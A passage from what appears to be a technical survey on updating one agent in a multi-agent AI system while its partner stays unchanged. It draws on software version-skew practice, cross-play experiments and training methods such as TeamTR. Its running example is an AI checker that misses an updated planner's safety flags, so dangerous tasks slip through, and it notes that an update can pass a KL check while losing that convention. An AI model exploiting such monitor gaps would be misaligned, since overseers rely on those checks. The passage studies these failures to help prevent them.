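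For the planner and checker, the equivalent is to run two matched teams, old with old and new with new, and keep each task with the team that started it. If each team handles half the tasks, about 0.8 dangerous tasks get through per day, halfway between 1.2 and 0.4. If the software assigning the work instead picks a planner and a checker independently at random, each of the four pairings handles a quarter of the tasks. About 2.3 dangerous tasks then get through per day if the new checker recognises all the old flags, and about 3.7 if it recognises only 70% of them.

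Some AI companies already do part of this. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of an account by Anthropic, describes gradually shifting traffic from old versions of an agent system to new ones while both keep running. A gradual shift limits how many tasks a bad release can affect. To also prevent old and new agents from being paired on the same task, the software must send every later step of a task to the team that began it.

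Old teams may have to keep running for a long time. Restate's *dealing with versioning in long running agents* notes that an agent may take weeks over a task that needs human approval or extensive research, whereas a packet crosses a network in a moment. The developer has to keep the old planner and checker available until the last such task ends, which may be impossible if a provider withdraws the model either one runs on. If the checker is permanently frozen, there is no matched new team to move to.

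The theorem covers only properties of individual packets, so it doesn't cover, for instance, whether packets arrive in order. Reitblatt and colleagues therefore describe a stronger version that keeps all the packets of one connection on the same rules. Agents' tasks are often connected too, through shared files or a shared memory. If the new planner leaves a note that the old checker later reads while working on another task, the two versions have mixed even though each task stayed with one team. This is closer to the problem in F1, where servers on different versions share data.

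### Adapters, and the requests they must refuse

Keeping versions apart is not always possible, so a third approach translates between them. Ajmani, Liskov and Shrira, in *Scheduling and Simulation* (2003), propose adapters that let one machine answer requests in several versions. A machine that has not yet upgraded uses a "future" adapter to answer requests in the new version, and an upgraded machine uses a "past" adapter to answer requests in the old one. Each request includes the sender's version number, so the receiving machine can pass it to the right adapter. Adapters can form a chain across several versions, and an upgrade's designer needs to understand only the new version and the one before it.

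Even the best adapter must refuse some requests. Suppose the old version of a program stores a collection that can only grow, and the new version also allows deletions. A future adapter has to reject any deletion. If it carried one out, users of the old version would see an item vanish, which their version doesn't allow. If it merely hid the item from users of the new version, the two groups would disagree about what the collection contains.

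*Automatic Software Upgrades for Distributed Systems* (Ajmani, Liskov and colleagues, 2005) describes what happens after the machine upgrades. A machine may never refuse requests in its current version, so it must now accept deletions. But the old version guaranteed that items would stay in the collection, so the machine must refuse old-version requests that would reveal a deletion, such as a check for whether an item is present. Users still on the old version can therefore lose a service because of the upgrade.

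The old version's guarantees determine which requests must fail. If the old collection is allowed to keep items that the new one has deleted, no request needs to fail. In another example, a file server replaces simple permissions with detailed access lists. Users of the old permissions may see odd changes to who can open a file, but Ajmani and colleagues let every request through because an administrator could always make such changes and the old system never guaranteed that access would stay the same.

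The case of the shrinking collection could easily arise with flags. Suppose the old planner never withdraws a flag, so the old checker leaves its reviews until the end of the day. The new planner sometimes withdraws a flag when it learns more about a task. If an adapter passes on the withdrawal, the task disappears from the checker's list before anyone reviews it. If the adapter ignores the withdrawal, the planner may go ahead with a task the checker still has listed for review. The adapter should refuse the withdrawal, so that the planner treats the task as still flagged. Ajmani and colleagues could rely on callers built to cope with failed requests. A planner based on a language model might instead look for another way to finish the task, so the developer would have to test how it responds to a refusal.

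An adapter could also translate the new planner's flags for the old checker, but some translations may fail. A safer fallback is to refuse any task whose flag the checker can't read. If the planner puts its flags in a separate field, ordinary software can detect a flag even when the checker can't read it, and hold the task for a person. Of the new planner's 19.8 flags a day, about 5.9 would go to a person. If that person stops all of those tasks, about 0.3 dangerous tasks a day get through, compared with 6.3 when the checker ignores flags it doesn't recognise.

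### Published limits on version skew

Some software projects publish how far apart the versions of their parts may be. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has central servers and a small program called the kubelet on each machine. Its *Version Skew Policy* for version 1.36 requires the central servers to be within one minor version of each other. A kubelet may be up to three minor versions older than the central servers but never newer. Central servers at 1.36 can therefore work with kubelets from 1.33 to 1.36. If some of the central servers are still at 1.35, the range narrows to 1.33 to 1.35. Because kubelets can't be newer, operators must upgrade the central servers first.

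Kubernetes chose the limit of three for practical reasons, not because of a theorem. The limit was two until 2023, when *KEP-3935*, a design proposal, argued for raising it and remarked that there was "nothing magical about the number 2". Under the old limit, customers who upgraded once a year had to replace the software on every machine twice. Before changing the rule, the project planned tests of the wider gap and checked two years of past releases for changes that would have caused trouble. It found a handful, and would have had to delay each by one release.

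Kubernetes developers use the same order as the three-step update of the planner and checker for features that could cause security problems if only some parts had them. They first add support on the individual machines and turn the feature on centrally only when every supported version has it. With a limit of two versions, this took about eight months, so they usually reserved it for changes where a mismatch would do real damage.

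The search system Elasticsearch has a stricter rule. According to Elastic's *Troubleshoot upgrades*, its machines may run two versions at once but never more, and only during an upgrade. New functions stay off, or run in a compatible mode, until the last machine running the old version leaves. After that, old-version machines can no longer join. But if all the remaining old-version machines drop out by accident, the system treats the upgrade as finished and turns on the new functions, which the operator cannot reverse.

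Any such rule depends on knowing which versions are running. When Ajmani and colleagues tested their upgrade system on 205 machines, the central database never received confirmation from 54 of them. A developer who dropped the old flag wording because no old planner had reported lately could accidentally cut off old planners that were still running.

### What carries over to trained agents

The F1 proofs cover a short list of operations and show what each one does to an index in each state. Nobody can write such a list for a trained checker. How reliably it recognises each wording has to be measured, and learning the new wording may make it worse at the old one. Suppose the retrained checker recognises 97% of old flags and 98% of new ones. About 1.8 dangerous tasks a day then get through while the old planner is still running, and 0.8 after the planner switches. The order of steps is still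 well worth keeping, since 1.8 is far better than 6.3, but it no longer guarantees that every stage is at least as safe as the start.

The developer can measure these rates before each step. To be 95% confident that the checker recognises at least 99% of old flags, the developer needs about 300 flagged tasks without a single failure, which takes about 16 days because the old planner produces 19 flags a day. The last step also changes, because a programmer can delete the rule for an old wording, but a trained checker has to be retrained to stop recognising one, with unpredictable side effects. It is probably better to let the checker keep recognising the old wording.

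Keeping each task with one matched team is the procedure that carries over best to agents, because nobody needs to know what the agents rely on. If tests show that the old team and the new team each let through an acceptable number of dangerous tasks, then any split of similar tasks between them will also let through an acceptable number, provided the tasks don't affect one another. The evidence is still statistical, but the developer can test both teams directly.

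Limiting how far apart versions can be is still useful because it reduces the number of pairings the developer has to test. If planners and checkers may each be any of four versions, there are 16 pairings. Requiring the checker to be at least as new as the planner, much as Kubernetes does with its central servers and kubelets, cuts this to 10, and also allowing only two versions of each cuts it to 3. But the number of versions between two models is a poor measure of how different they are. Neighbouring F1 schemas differ by one small documented step, whereas a single new release of a language model may change how an agent words its flags, orders its work and responds to refusals.

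The guarantee that an adapter will refuse the right requests does not carry over, because an adapter can refuse to withdraw a flag only if somebody has written down that flags are permanent. If the checker learned to postpone its reviews because no flag ever disappeared during training, nobody would know that the adapter should refuse to withdraw one. Restate describes a related difficulty with a single agent. The record of what the agent has done is in a database, while the instructions for interpreting that record are in the program's code, and the two have separate versions. A programmer can add a check to ordinary software at the point where old and new behaviour diverge, but in an agent that point is inside the model's reasoning, where there is no line of code to attach a check to. Developers can regain some control by moving safety conventions out of free text and into labelled fields,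 where ordinary software can check the version and stop a task that doesn't match.

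## Experiments that pair agents which did not learn together

A retrained agent and its frozen partner did not learn together. Researchers test pairs like this in cross-play, usually to find out whether an agent can cooperate with strangers or with people. Most of the agents in these tests were therefore created separately, rather than being old and new versions of one agent.

### Hanabi and the cross-play gap

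Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards in order, from 1 to 5, in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. Players can give hints that tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. There are too few hints to describe every card, so experienced players agree on extra meanings. The same kind of hint may mean "play this card" or "don't discard this card", depending on where the card sits in the hand. A player who mistakes the second meaning for the first can lose the team one of its lives, and researchers usually score a game as zero if the team loses all its lives.

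Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested four agents that had learned Hanabi by the same standard method from different random starting points. The agents averaged 24.53 points when paired with copies of themselves and 15.63 when paired with one another. Because the game and training method were the same throughout, the loss of 8.9 points comes almost entirely from mismatched conventions. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent to retraining one agent in a team from scratch with an unchanged method.

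Agents paired with partners they did not train with can do worse than agents that do nothing. Overcooked V2 is a simulated kitchen in which two cooks may have different information about the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Across six kitchens, the average scores of agents trained by self-play ranged from 145 to 195 with their training partners, but from −81 to 40 with agents from other runs of the same method. In four of the six kitchens, the average with agents from other runs was below zero, the score two cooks would get by standing still.

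In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed an early remedy called Other-Play, which uses a game's symmetries, such as the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. During training, the method relabels interchangeable things differently for the two partners, so a private code like "a red hint means discard" stops working and the agents have to find a less arbitrary convention. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game with cards, Other-Play agents scored 6.6 with themselves and 4.8 with partners from other training runs, against 7.5 and 1.6 for the standard method. But Other-Play depends on somebody knowing the symmetries, and in the Overcooked V2 kitchens its average scores between runs were still only −11 to 62.

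A training method can also make agents from its separate runs work well together without making them compatible with other agents. Adding a stronger incentive to keep choices random during training raised the standard method's Hanabi score from 15.63 to 24.43 when agents from different runs were paired, almost the same as in self-play. But these agents averaged 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions human players use and scores 21.05 with itself. With bots trained on records of human games, they scored 11.64, slightly below the standard agents' 13.60. A developer who changes the training method as well as the agent therefore can't rely on the new method's reputation for compatibility, and has to test the new agent with its existing partner.

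### Learning beside a frozen partner

The obvious way to make a new agent work well with an old partner is to train it with that partner. The partner's policy is fixed, which also keeps the new agent's learning stable.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) compared training methods in a simulated spacecraft landing. One agent controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. In one of the methods, one agent learns for 20,000 time steps, about 85 landing attempts, while the other stays frozen, and then the two swap. They argue that in very short phases, what the agent learns depends mostly on the luck of the starting positions, and the partner changes again before the agent has adjusted. In very long phases, they argue, the agent fits itself to one partner's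 peculiarities and forgets more general skills. They report no comparison of phase lengths, so 20,000 steps is a design choice for this task and not a measured optimum.

The other methods trained the main-engine agent with 45 frozen partners, choosing one at random for each attempt. This variety didn't fully prevent overfitting. One method drew partners from a population of already trained agents, and another drew them from different stages of training. When the agents met partners made by other procedures, their scores fell by 35 and 48 points respectively, from about 280. The score of the agents that had learned by alternating fell by 20, which could be chance. A fourth set of agents, trained with partners that had human-like reaction delays and imprecise perception, scored 63 points higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones. This gain overstates how well they adapted,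 because the delayed partners were the hardest for all the agents. When compared on partners new to both, these agents scored about the same as those trained by either population method.

Overfitting to a frozen partner is sometimes useful to a developer. If the old checker will stay in service for a year, the developer wants a planner that fits it closely. The close fit becomes a problem when somebody updates the checker, because the planner is still fitted to the old one.

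Retraining the planner with each new checker creates a different problem, because the planner may lose the habits that suited the previous checker. Nekoei and colleagues built Lifelong Hanabi in 2021 to study this kind of forgetting. The testbed trains an agent with a sequence of partners and tests it with earlier ones to measure how much it has retained. The planner needs to retain habits that suit earlier checkers if the team has several checkers on different versions, or if the developer may have to return to an old checker after a faulty release.

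### Language models that meet as strangers

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether language models work better with unfamiliar partners than agents that learn a game from scratch do. Language models might do better because they were all trained on much the same text and can reason about what a stranger would do.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. In the game they analysed most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which Bob cannot see. She can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, and neither choice loses points. She can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, or end the game and earn 1 point. If the game goes on, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can stop and earn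 half a point.

Partners who share a code for the light score 10 every time. Strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points overall once Bob has seen the animal and named it. If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, the light is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average. This is more than 5 only if p is above 75%. If a developer updates Bob, p may fall well below that, but a frozen Alice that has not been told will go on using the light.

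The language models often used the light without good reason. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean dog, and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini 3 Pro was consistent, so it did well with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%. It then turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, even when paired with copies of themselves.

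Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs to play the games. These programs scored clearly worse when paired with one another than with copies of themselves, even when the same model had written both programs in separate runs. Many relied on some ordering of the words. Some matched "cat" with "on" because each seemed to come first in its pair, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and so matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it changes with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

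Chirra and colleagues found far better cooperation between programs. They gave each model the rules of a game, tools for writing and running code, and up to two hours. They told it to write a program that would do well with programs others had written independently, but it could test its program only by pairing it with itself. In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 134 to 231 points with themselves and 130 to 218 with programs from the model's other runs. Pairs of programs by different models also cooperated well. In every Overcooked V2 and Yokai set-up tested, they scored more than pairs of agents from separate runs of the best previous method.

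| | Hayler and colleagues | Chirra and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that wrote programs | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Tasks | Nine small games | Overcooked V2, Yokai, Hanabi |
| How agents act | Choose each move in text, or follow a program written in one attempt | Follow a program that the model has tested and revised |
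| Cross-play result | Frequent failures and large gaps | Best results so far in Overcooked V2 and Yokai, but not in Hanabi |

Hayler and colleagues found that their program-writing agents were more brittle than those acting in text, so writing code doesn't explain the difference. Better models and repeated revision both seem to matter. Chirra and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in ten game set-ups. In 25 of the 30 cases, revised programs had higher cross-play scores than programs written in one attempt. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. GPT-6 Astra's one-attempt programs scored higher in cross-play than the revised programs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, in all ten set-ups.

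The tasks probably explain some of the rest. A kitchen shift lasts long enough for a cook to notice that a dish was wrong and try another signal, as some of the programs do. The cat-and-dog game allows only one signal and one guess. Chirra and colleagues did not run the nine small games, so it is unknown whether the newest coding agents would pass them.

Nor does a newer model always make the safer choice. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. This is one of the few comparisons here between successive models from one company, and it suggests that a team relying on the older model's caution could lose it through a routine upgrade. (They did not pair the two models with each other.)

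### Instructions and written conventions

The developer's choice of goal also affects compatibility. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise only the scores their programs got when paired with themselves, the more capable models scored higher but also showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A stronger model is better at finding a private code that works only with itself. Choosing between candidate planners by their scores with their own new checkers is therefore risky, because the highest scorer may work worst with the old checker.

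A shared written rule can help. Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short instruction to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. In the cat-and-dog game, the agents then consistently chose to remove the wall. Among agents acting in text, the rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when agents wrote programs. It also made agents too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

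Writing down the actual convention worked better in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a description of the human conventions that the Will-Hanabi bot follows. With the description, the average score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs when paired with the bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the bot's 21.05 with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 7.42 to 18.54. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs got worse, and even when paired with themselves their average fell from 13.82 to 1.54. Since the bot is a frozen partner, these results are good evidence for documenting conventions before an update, at least where the new agent is capable enough to follow the document.

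### Agents that leave notes for one another

Agents in these games know that they have a partner, but those in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) did not. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. The instructions presented this place as part of each agent's own workspace, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each had half of the numbers needed for one calculation, so neither could finish without a result that the other had written down.

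A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and ran each model in 50 groups, or "worlds". At least one agent read another agent's note in all 50 worlds with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 4 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5. Both agents in the pair got the right answer in 39 worlds with Haiku and in one with Sonnet.

In the original laboratory, the two models ran at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at low effort, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at its default because the provider's software rejected the low setting for that model. This mismatch could have caused the difference there. In the replication, both models ran at low effort and the difference was just as large, so effort is unlikely to be the main cause.

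"Coordination" here means only that one agent read another's note. It doesn't show that the agents intended to cooperate, and some wrote notes just as often when the store really was private. Sonnet 5 could use a partner's result. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, its pairs succeeded in 48 of 50 worlds in one laboratory and all 50 in the other. The main difference was that agents running Sonnet 5 rarely wrote down their half. In the replication, at least one of the two agents that needed each other wrote down its half in only 16 of 50 worlds, compared with all 50 for Haiku 4.5.

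Each world ran copies of a single model, so this is self-play, and nobody has tested a mixed pair in this set-up. The results suggest that if a developer replaced one Haiku agent with Sonnet, the remaining Haiku agent might often look for a note that wasn't there. The Sonnet agent could still use the Haiku agent's notes if they were already in the store when it looked. A test that measured only the Sonnet agent could therefore miss that the Haiku agent had lost its partner's help.

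An edit to the instructions can have as large an effect as a new model. GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's notes in 50 of 50 worlds when their instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, they did so in 1 of 50, in both laboratories. The agents without the instruction all looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but almost none looked again after a partner wrote something. A developer tidying up a prompt could easily delete such a sentence because it doesn't mention other agents.

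### When mixed pairs do better

Mixed pairs sometimes outperform matched ones. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two language models share a stock of resources that each needed for its own projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both bought resources at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned a reward that round. The researchers measured efficiency as the pair's joint reward divided by the highest possible joint reward.

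When the agents' goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet 4.5. The mixed pair asked for too much in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 22.7% for the GPT-5 mini pair and 30.0% for the Sonnet 4.5 pair. If those failed rounds count as harm, the harm due to the mix is 10.6 − 30.0 = −19.4 percentage points, measured against the Sonnet 4.5 pair.

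Two copies of GPT-5 mini still found the best possible split slightly more often than the mixed pair, in 38.4% of rounds against 34.4%, so the mixed pair did better mainly by avoiding disasters. Its advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible. With no conflict, the mixed pair reached 97.9%, against 94.0% and 91.1%. In the middle condition, GPT-5 mini paired with Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 77.4%, against 85.6% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

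Yao and colleagues suggest that different behaviour helps when agents' goals conflict. Two robots passing in a corridor need to follow the same rule, but at a doorway wide enough for only one, they need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage, where each kept trying to let the other go first. Two cars that both yield can get stuck where a yielding car and an assertive one would pass, so developers can't assume that updating every agent to the same version will prevent coordination failures.

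A mixed pair can also do better because the new agent is more skilled and has kept the old partner's conventions. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network on Hanabi through self-play while pushing it towards the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the human conventions. Paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, the agents averaged 21.97, a little more than the bot scores with a copy of itself. In self-play they scored 24.28, almost as high as agents trained with the standard method. This is the ideal result for an update, because the team improves as soon as the new agent arrives, even though its partner hasn't changed.

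In some games of the negotiation experiment, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds each time a new round began, which is closer to replacing the agent. The share of rounds with the best possible split fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but rose slightly for Sonnet 4.5. Forgetting occasionally helped when goals were fully compatible. Pairs of Qwen agents with intact memories repeated a poor split in 31 of the 51 cases where they could have improved on it, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped.

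### What cross-play can show about an update

Cross-play can show that two agents with excellent records may still fail together. Developers can't use it to estimate the expected loss from a particular update, because most of the pairs in these experiments trained separately. A new version often starts from the old one's parameters or learns from much of the same data, so it may keep more of the old conventions than a separately trained agent would. A small update could then reduce the score by far less than the 8.9 points lost between separate runs in Hanabi. But the loss could also be large if training rewards a new agent only for its score with new partners, because that reward does not favor keeping the old conventions. Few of these studies measured how the loss grows from one version to the next.

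Average scores can also mislead when the agents have different jobs. Cross-play studies usually average over both ways of assigning the roles, which suits a game where the players are interchangeable. In the invented example of the planner and checker, the new planner with the old checker lets through 6.3 dangerous tasks a day. If the new checker recognises all the old flags, the old planner with the new checker lets through 1.2. The average, about 3.8, is wrong for both teams and doesn't show that updating the checker first is safe.

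Differences between training runs are another reason to test each new agent. For the standard Hanabi agents, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in an average, was 0.02 points in self-play but 2.13 in cross-play. Four runs that score almost the same in self-play can therefore differ greatly in how well they work with a given partner. A developer could train several candidate planners and install the one that works best with the old checker. The chosen planner then needs a second test on fresh tasks, because the best first score among several candidates is usually partly due to luck.

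## Experiments that replace one language model in a working team

Most cross-play experiments pair agents that have never worked together, but a developer who updates one agent usually starts with a team that already works. Several studies from 2026 change one language model in such a team and then measure task success, such as the share of maths problems solved, but none of them measures harm. Since a few extra failures barely change an overall success rate, a team could do well in any of these studies even after losing a safety convention.

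### Training on conversations the team no longer has

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that take turns adding messages to one shared conversation. The developer trains such a team in stages and updates each agent once per stage. Training needs sample conversations, which take a lot of compute to generate, so developers often generate one batch at the start of the stage and use it for every agent. But updating the first agent changes the messages it writes, so the second agent learns to answer messages that the first no longer writes. When the third agent trains, two of its partners have changed since the batch was generated.

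TeamTR, the training method that Xie and colleagues propose, generates fresh conversations after every update. It also caps the KL divergence between each agent's old and new policies, averaged over the agent's messages, at a small number δ.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much a stage improves the team's expected reward. It adds up the estimated gains from the n updates, then subtracts an allowance for estimation errors and a penalty for the changing conversations. With fresh conversations, the penalty is

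C · n · √δ

and with the old batch it is

C · (1 + 2 + ... + n) · √δ = C · n(n + 1)/2 · √δ

where C is a constant. The sum appears because each agent's penalty covers its own update and every earlier update that the old batch misses. For eight agents, the penalty is 36 units of C√δ with the old batch and 8 with fresh conversations.

To test this, Xie and colleagues trained teams of two to eight copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 30 stages. Both methods used the same total number of sample conversations. The accuracies are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

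| Agents | Penalty with old batch (units of C√δ) | Penalty with fresh conversations | Accuracy with old batch | Accuracy with TeamTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 75.8% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 71.2% | 86.8% |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | 66.3% | 87.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% |

Adding agents made the teams trained on old batches steadily worse, while the TeamTR teams improved slightly.

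Xie and colleagues also measured the gap between the gains estimated from the old batch and those estimated from fresh conversations. They report that it grew roughly as n to the power 1.94 with old batches and 1.07 with TeamTR. A power law fitted to the average gaps they list gives steeper growth, with exponents of about 2.3 and 1.2. The steeper growth with old batches is consistent with the theory, because the averages are almost exactly proportional to n(n − 1)/2, which is what the old batch adds to the penalty, and that expression also grows faster than n² over this range. The slower growth under TeamTR is only an experimental finding, because the theorem puts the same limit on the gap for both methods if both respect the KL limit.

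### Whether the bound guarantees anything

The constant in the penalty is

C = √2 · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and A is the largest size of any advantage, now measured in reward instead of cost. With γ = 0.9, A = 1 and the δ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the penalty for a single update is about 12.7. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 10, so a possible loss of 12.7 rules nothing out.

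A smaller δ doesn't help, because it shrinks the penalty and the largest possible gain by the same factor. An update within the KL limit can have a true surrogate gain of at most √2 · A · √δ / (1 − γ), which is about 1.4 here. The penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times that maximum for any δ, so it is nine times as large at γ = 0.9 and at least as large whenever γ is 0.5 or more. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a horizon of about two turns, too short for three agents to speak once each. So for realistic teams the bound can never certify that an update is an improvement, much as the safety-cost bounds could certify only tiny changes.

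Xie and colleagues call the version they compute during training a "training diagnostic", not a literal guarantee. It uses logged estimates, including a stand-in for the estimation error, which nobody can observe directly. In their runs, it tracked the measured improvement and mostly stayed below it, so it may still be useful as a warning.

The theorem also covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time, so it does not apply when agents write simultaneously or make overlapping tool calls.

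### What fresh data and small steps contribute

The case for TeamTR therefore rests on its experiments. One tested a team of three Qwen3-8B agents on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics exam. Full TeamTR reached 88.1% accuracy. Generating fresh conversations after every second update gave 79.3%, and using the old batch throughout gave 71.1%. Removing the KL limit gave only 68.3%, so fresh data alone is not enough. The order in which the agents updated hardly mattered, with accuracy between 86.9% and 87.5%, probably because all three started from the same model. The order can matter a great deal in a team whose agents have different jobs, such as the planner and checker.

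Reusing the old conversations, with more weight on those the changed agents would still be likely to produce, reached only 74.5% because a few conversations soon carried most of the weight. After one agent's update, a batch of 1,000 old conversations was worth about 420 fresh ones. After two updates it was worth about 180, and in a team of five it was worth about 40 after four updates. Generating fresh conversations used only 11% more tokens than using the old batch, so there was little reason to reuse old ones.

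The same problem affects a developer who updates only one agent. Logs of the old planner and checker working together are good training data for a new planner only if the checker has not changed since they were recorded. If somebody has retrained the checker, the developer needs new logs.

TeamTR's KL limit can miss changes to safety conventions. In the planner example, the new wording gave a KL divergence of about 0.35 on dangerous tasks. But if the planner writes one message per task and nothing else changes, the average over all the day's tasks is only 0.007, which is within TeamTR's limit of 0.01. The update would have passed even though it let more than five times as many dangerous tasks through. A developer could catch such updates by applying the limit separately to the messages that partners rely on for safety.

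### Replacing an agent with a stronger model

The updates described so far change an agent gradually, but Xie and colleagues replaced one entirely. They trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 20 stages, then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model more than five times its size. Accuracy on AIME24 immediately fell by 18.3 percentage points.

Much of this loss came from differences in instructions and formatting rather than mathematical ability. The two generations of models had different default instructions and tool-call formats, and some Qwen3 set-ups wrapped their reasoning in special tags. The researchers corrected these differences one at a time before adding an alignment step.

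| Changes made before the swap | Immediate drop on AIME24 (percentage points) | Accuracy after 20 more stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Also no reasoning tags | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Also one format for tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Also alignment on 500 contexts | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The three format changes removed about 12 points of the drop, and alignment removed about 3 more. The changes came in a fixed order, and a different order might change how much each one appears to contribute. Still, a developer could have avoided about two thirds of the drop without any training, by checking prompts, tags and message formats.

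The alignment step teaches the newcomer to behave like the agent it replaces:

1. The developer runs the old team and saves 500 contexts in which the outgoing agent has to write a message.
2. The outgoing agent writes its message in each context.
3. The developer trains the newcomer to give those messages a high probability, and stops when the average KL divergence between the two agents on these contexts falls below the limit.
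4. The newcomer joins the team, and ordinary training resumes.

This requires access to the newcomer's parameters and to the probabilities both models give to each token, the word-piece a language model writes at each step. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, which Xie and colleagues checked for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 1,000 pieces of text. Customers of a hosted model often cannot meet these conditions, but they can usually still match prompts and formats.

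If the limit is 0.01, the aligned larger model joins the team behaving much like the small one it replaces, because on average at most about 7 percentage points of probability can move from some messages to others. Its extra ability has to emerge in later training. That training also updates the other two agents, so the final 85.3% measures how well the whole team can adapt. The immediate drops of 18.3 and 2.9 points are better evidence about frozen partners, because only one agent has changed at that point.

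Alignment also covers only the sampled situations. If a developer drew 500 contexts at random from the planner's work, about 10 would involve dangerous tasks, and some rare kinds of danger would probably be missing. Xie and colleagues say their theory certifies only the updates that follow the replacement, not the replacement itself.

### Fitting the newcomer to its partners instead

A developer can also train the newcomer to suit the agents that remain. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a planner that divides a task into subgoals and an executor that turns the subgoals into tool calls. The planner proposes several plans for each task. The executor's policy stays fixed during this step, and the researchers measure the probability it gives to the correct tool calls after reading each plan. They then train the planner to prefer plans that make the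 correct calls more likely.

In the next step, they train the executor on the planner's plans, with a stronger model correcting the executor's mistakes, and the two steps alternate. The resulting teams beat existing methods by an average of 3.1% on the kinds of task used in training and 4.4% on others. The paper's proof that the team's expected reward never falls treats the probability of the correct calls as equivalent to the reward, but the two are only correlated.

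If the executor must stay frozen, only the first step is available. For the planner and checker, this would mean rewarding the new planner when the old checker stops a dangerous task. That directly targets the convention that matters, but the planner learns only the conventions that affect the training score. Copying the outgoing agent can preserve habits that nobody has noticed, along with that agent's mistakes. The two methods could be combined, but neither study tested that.

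### A guarantee that depends on a cautious start

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related training method by some of the same researchers. According to the paper, a developer can upgrade any agent to a stronger model without retraining the others, with a formal guarantee that the performance bound improves. Actual performance can still fall, because the bound is only a lower limit. The bound has the same penalty as TeamTR's. The paper also proves a ceiling on how much one update can add, and the penalty is at least as large as that ceiling whenever γ is 0.5 or more.

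The guarantee also requires the newcomer to start close to the agent it replaces. SAT achieves this by blending the two policies:

blend(a) ∝ newcomer(a)^(1/(1 + λ)) · old(a)^(λ/(1 + λ))

Here a is a possible action, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The blend is the newcomer when λ is 0 and approaches the old agent as λ grows. In each situation, the method uses the smallest λ that meets the KL limit.

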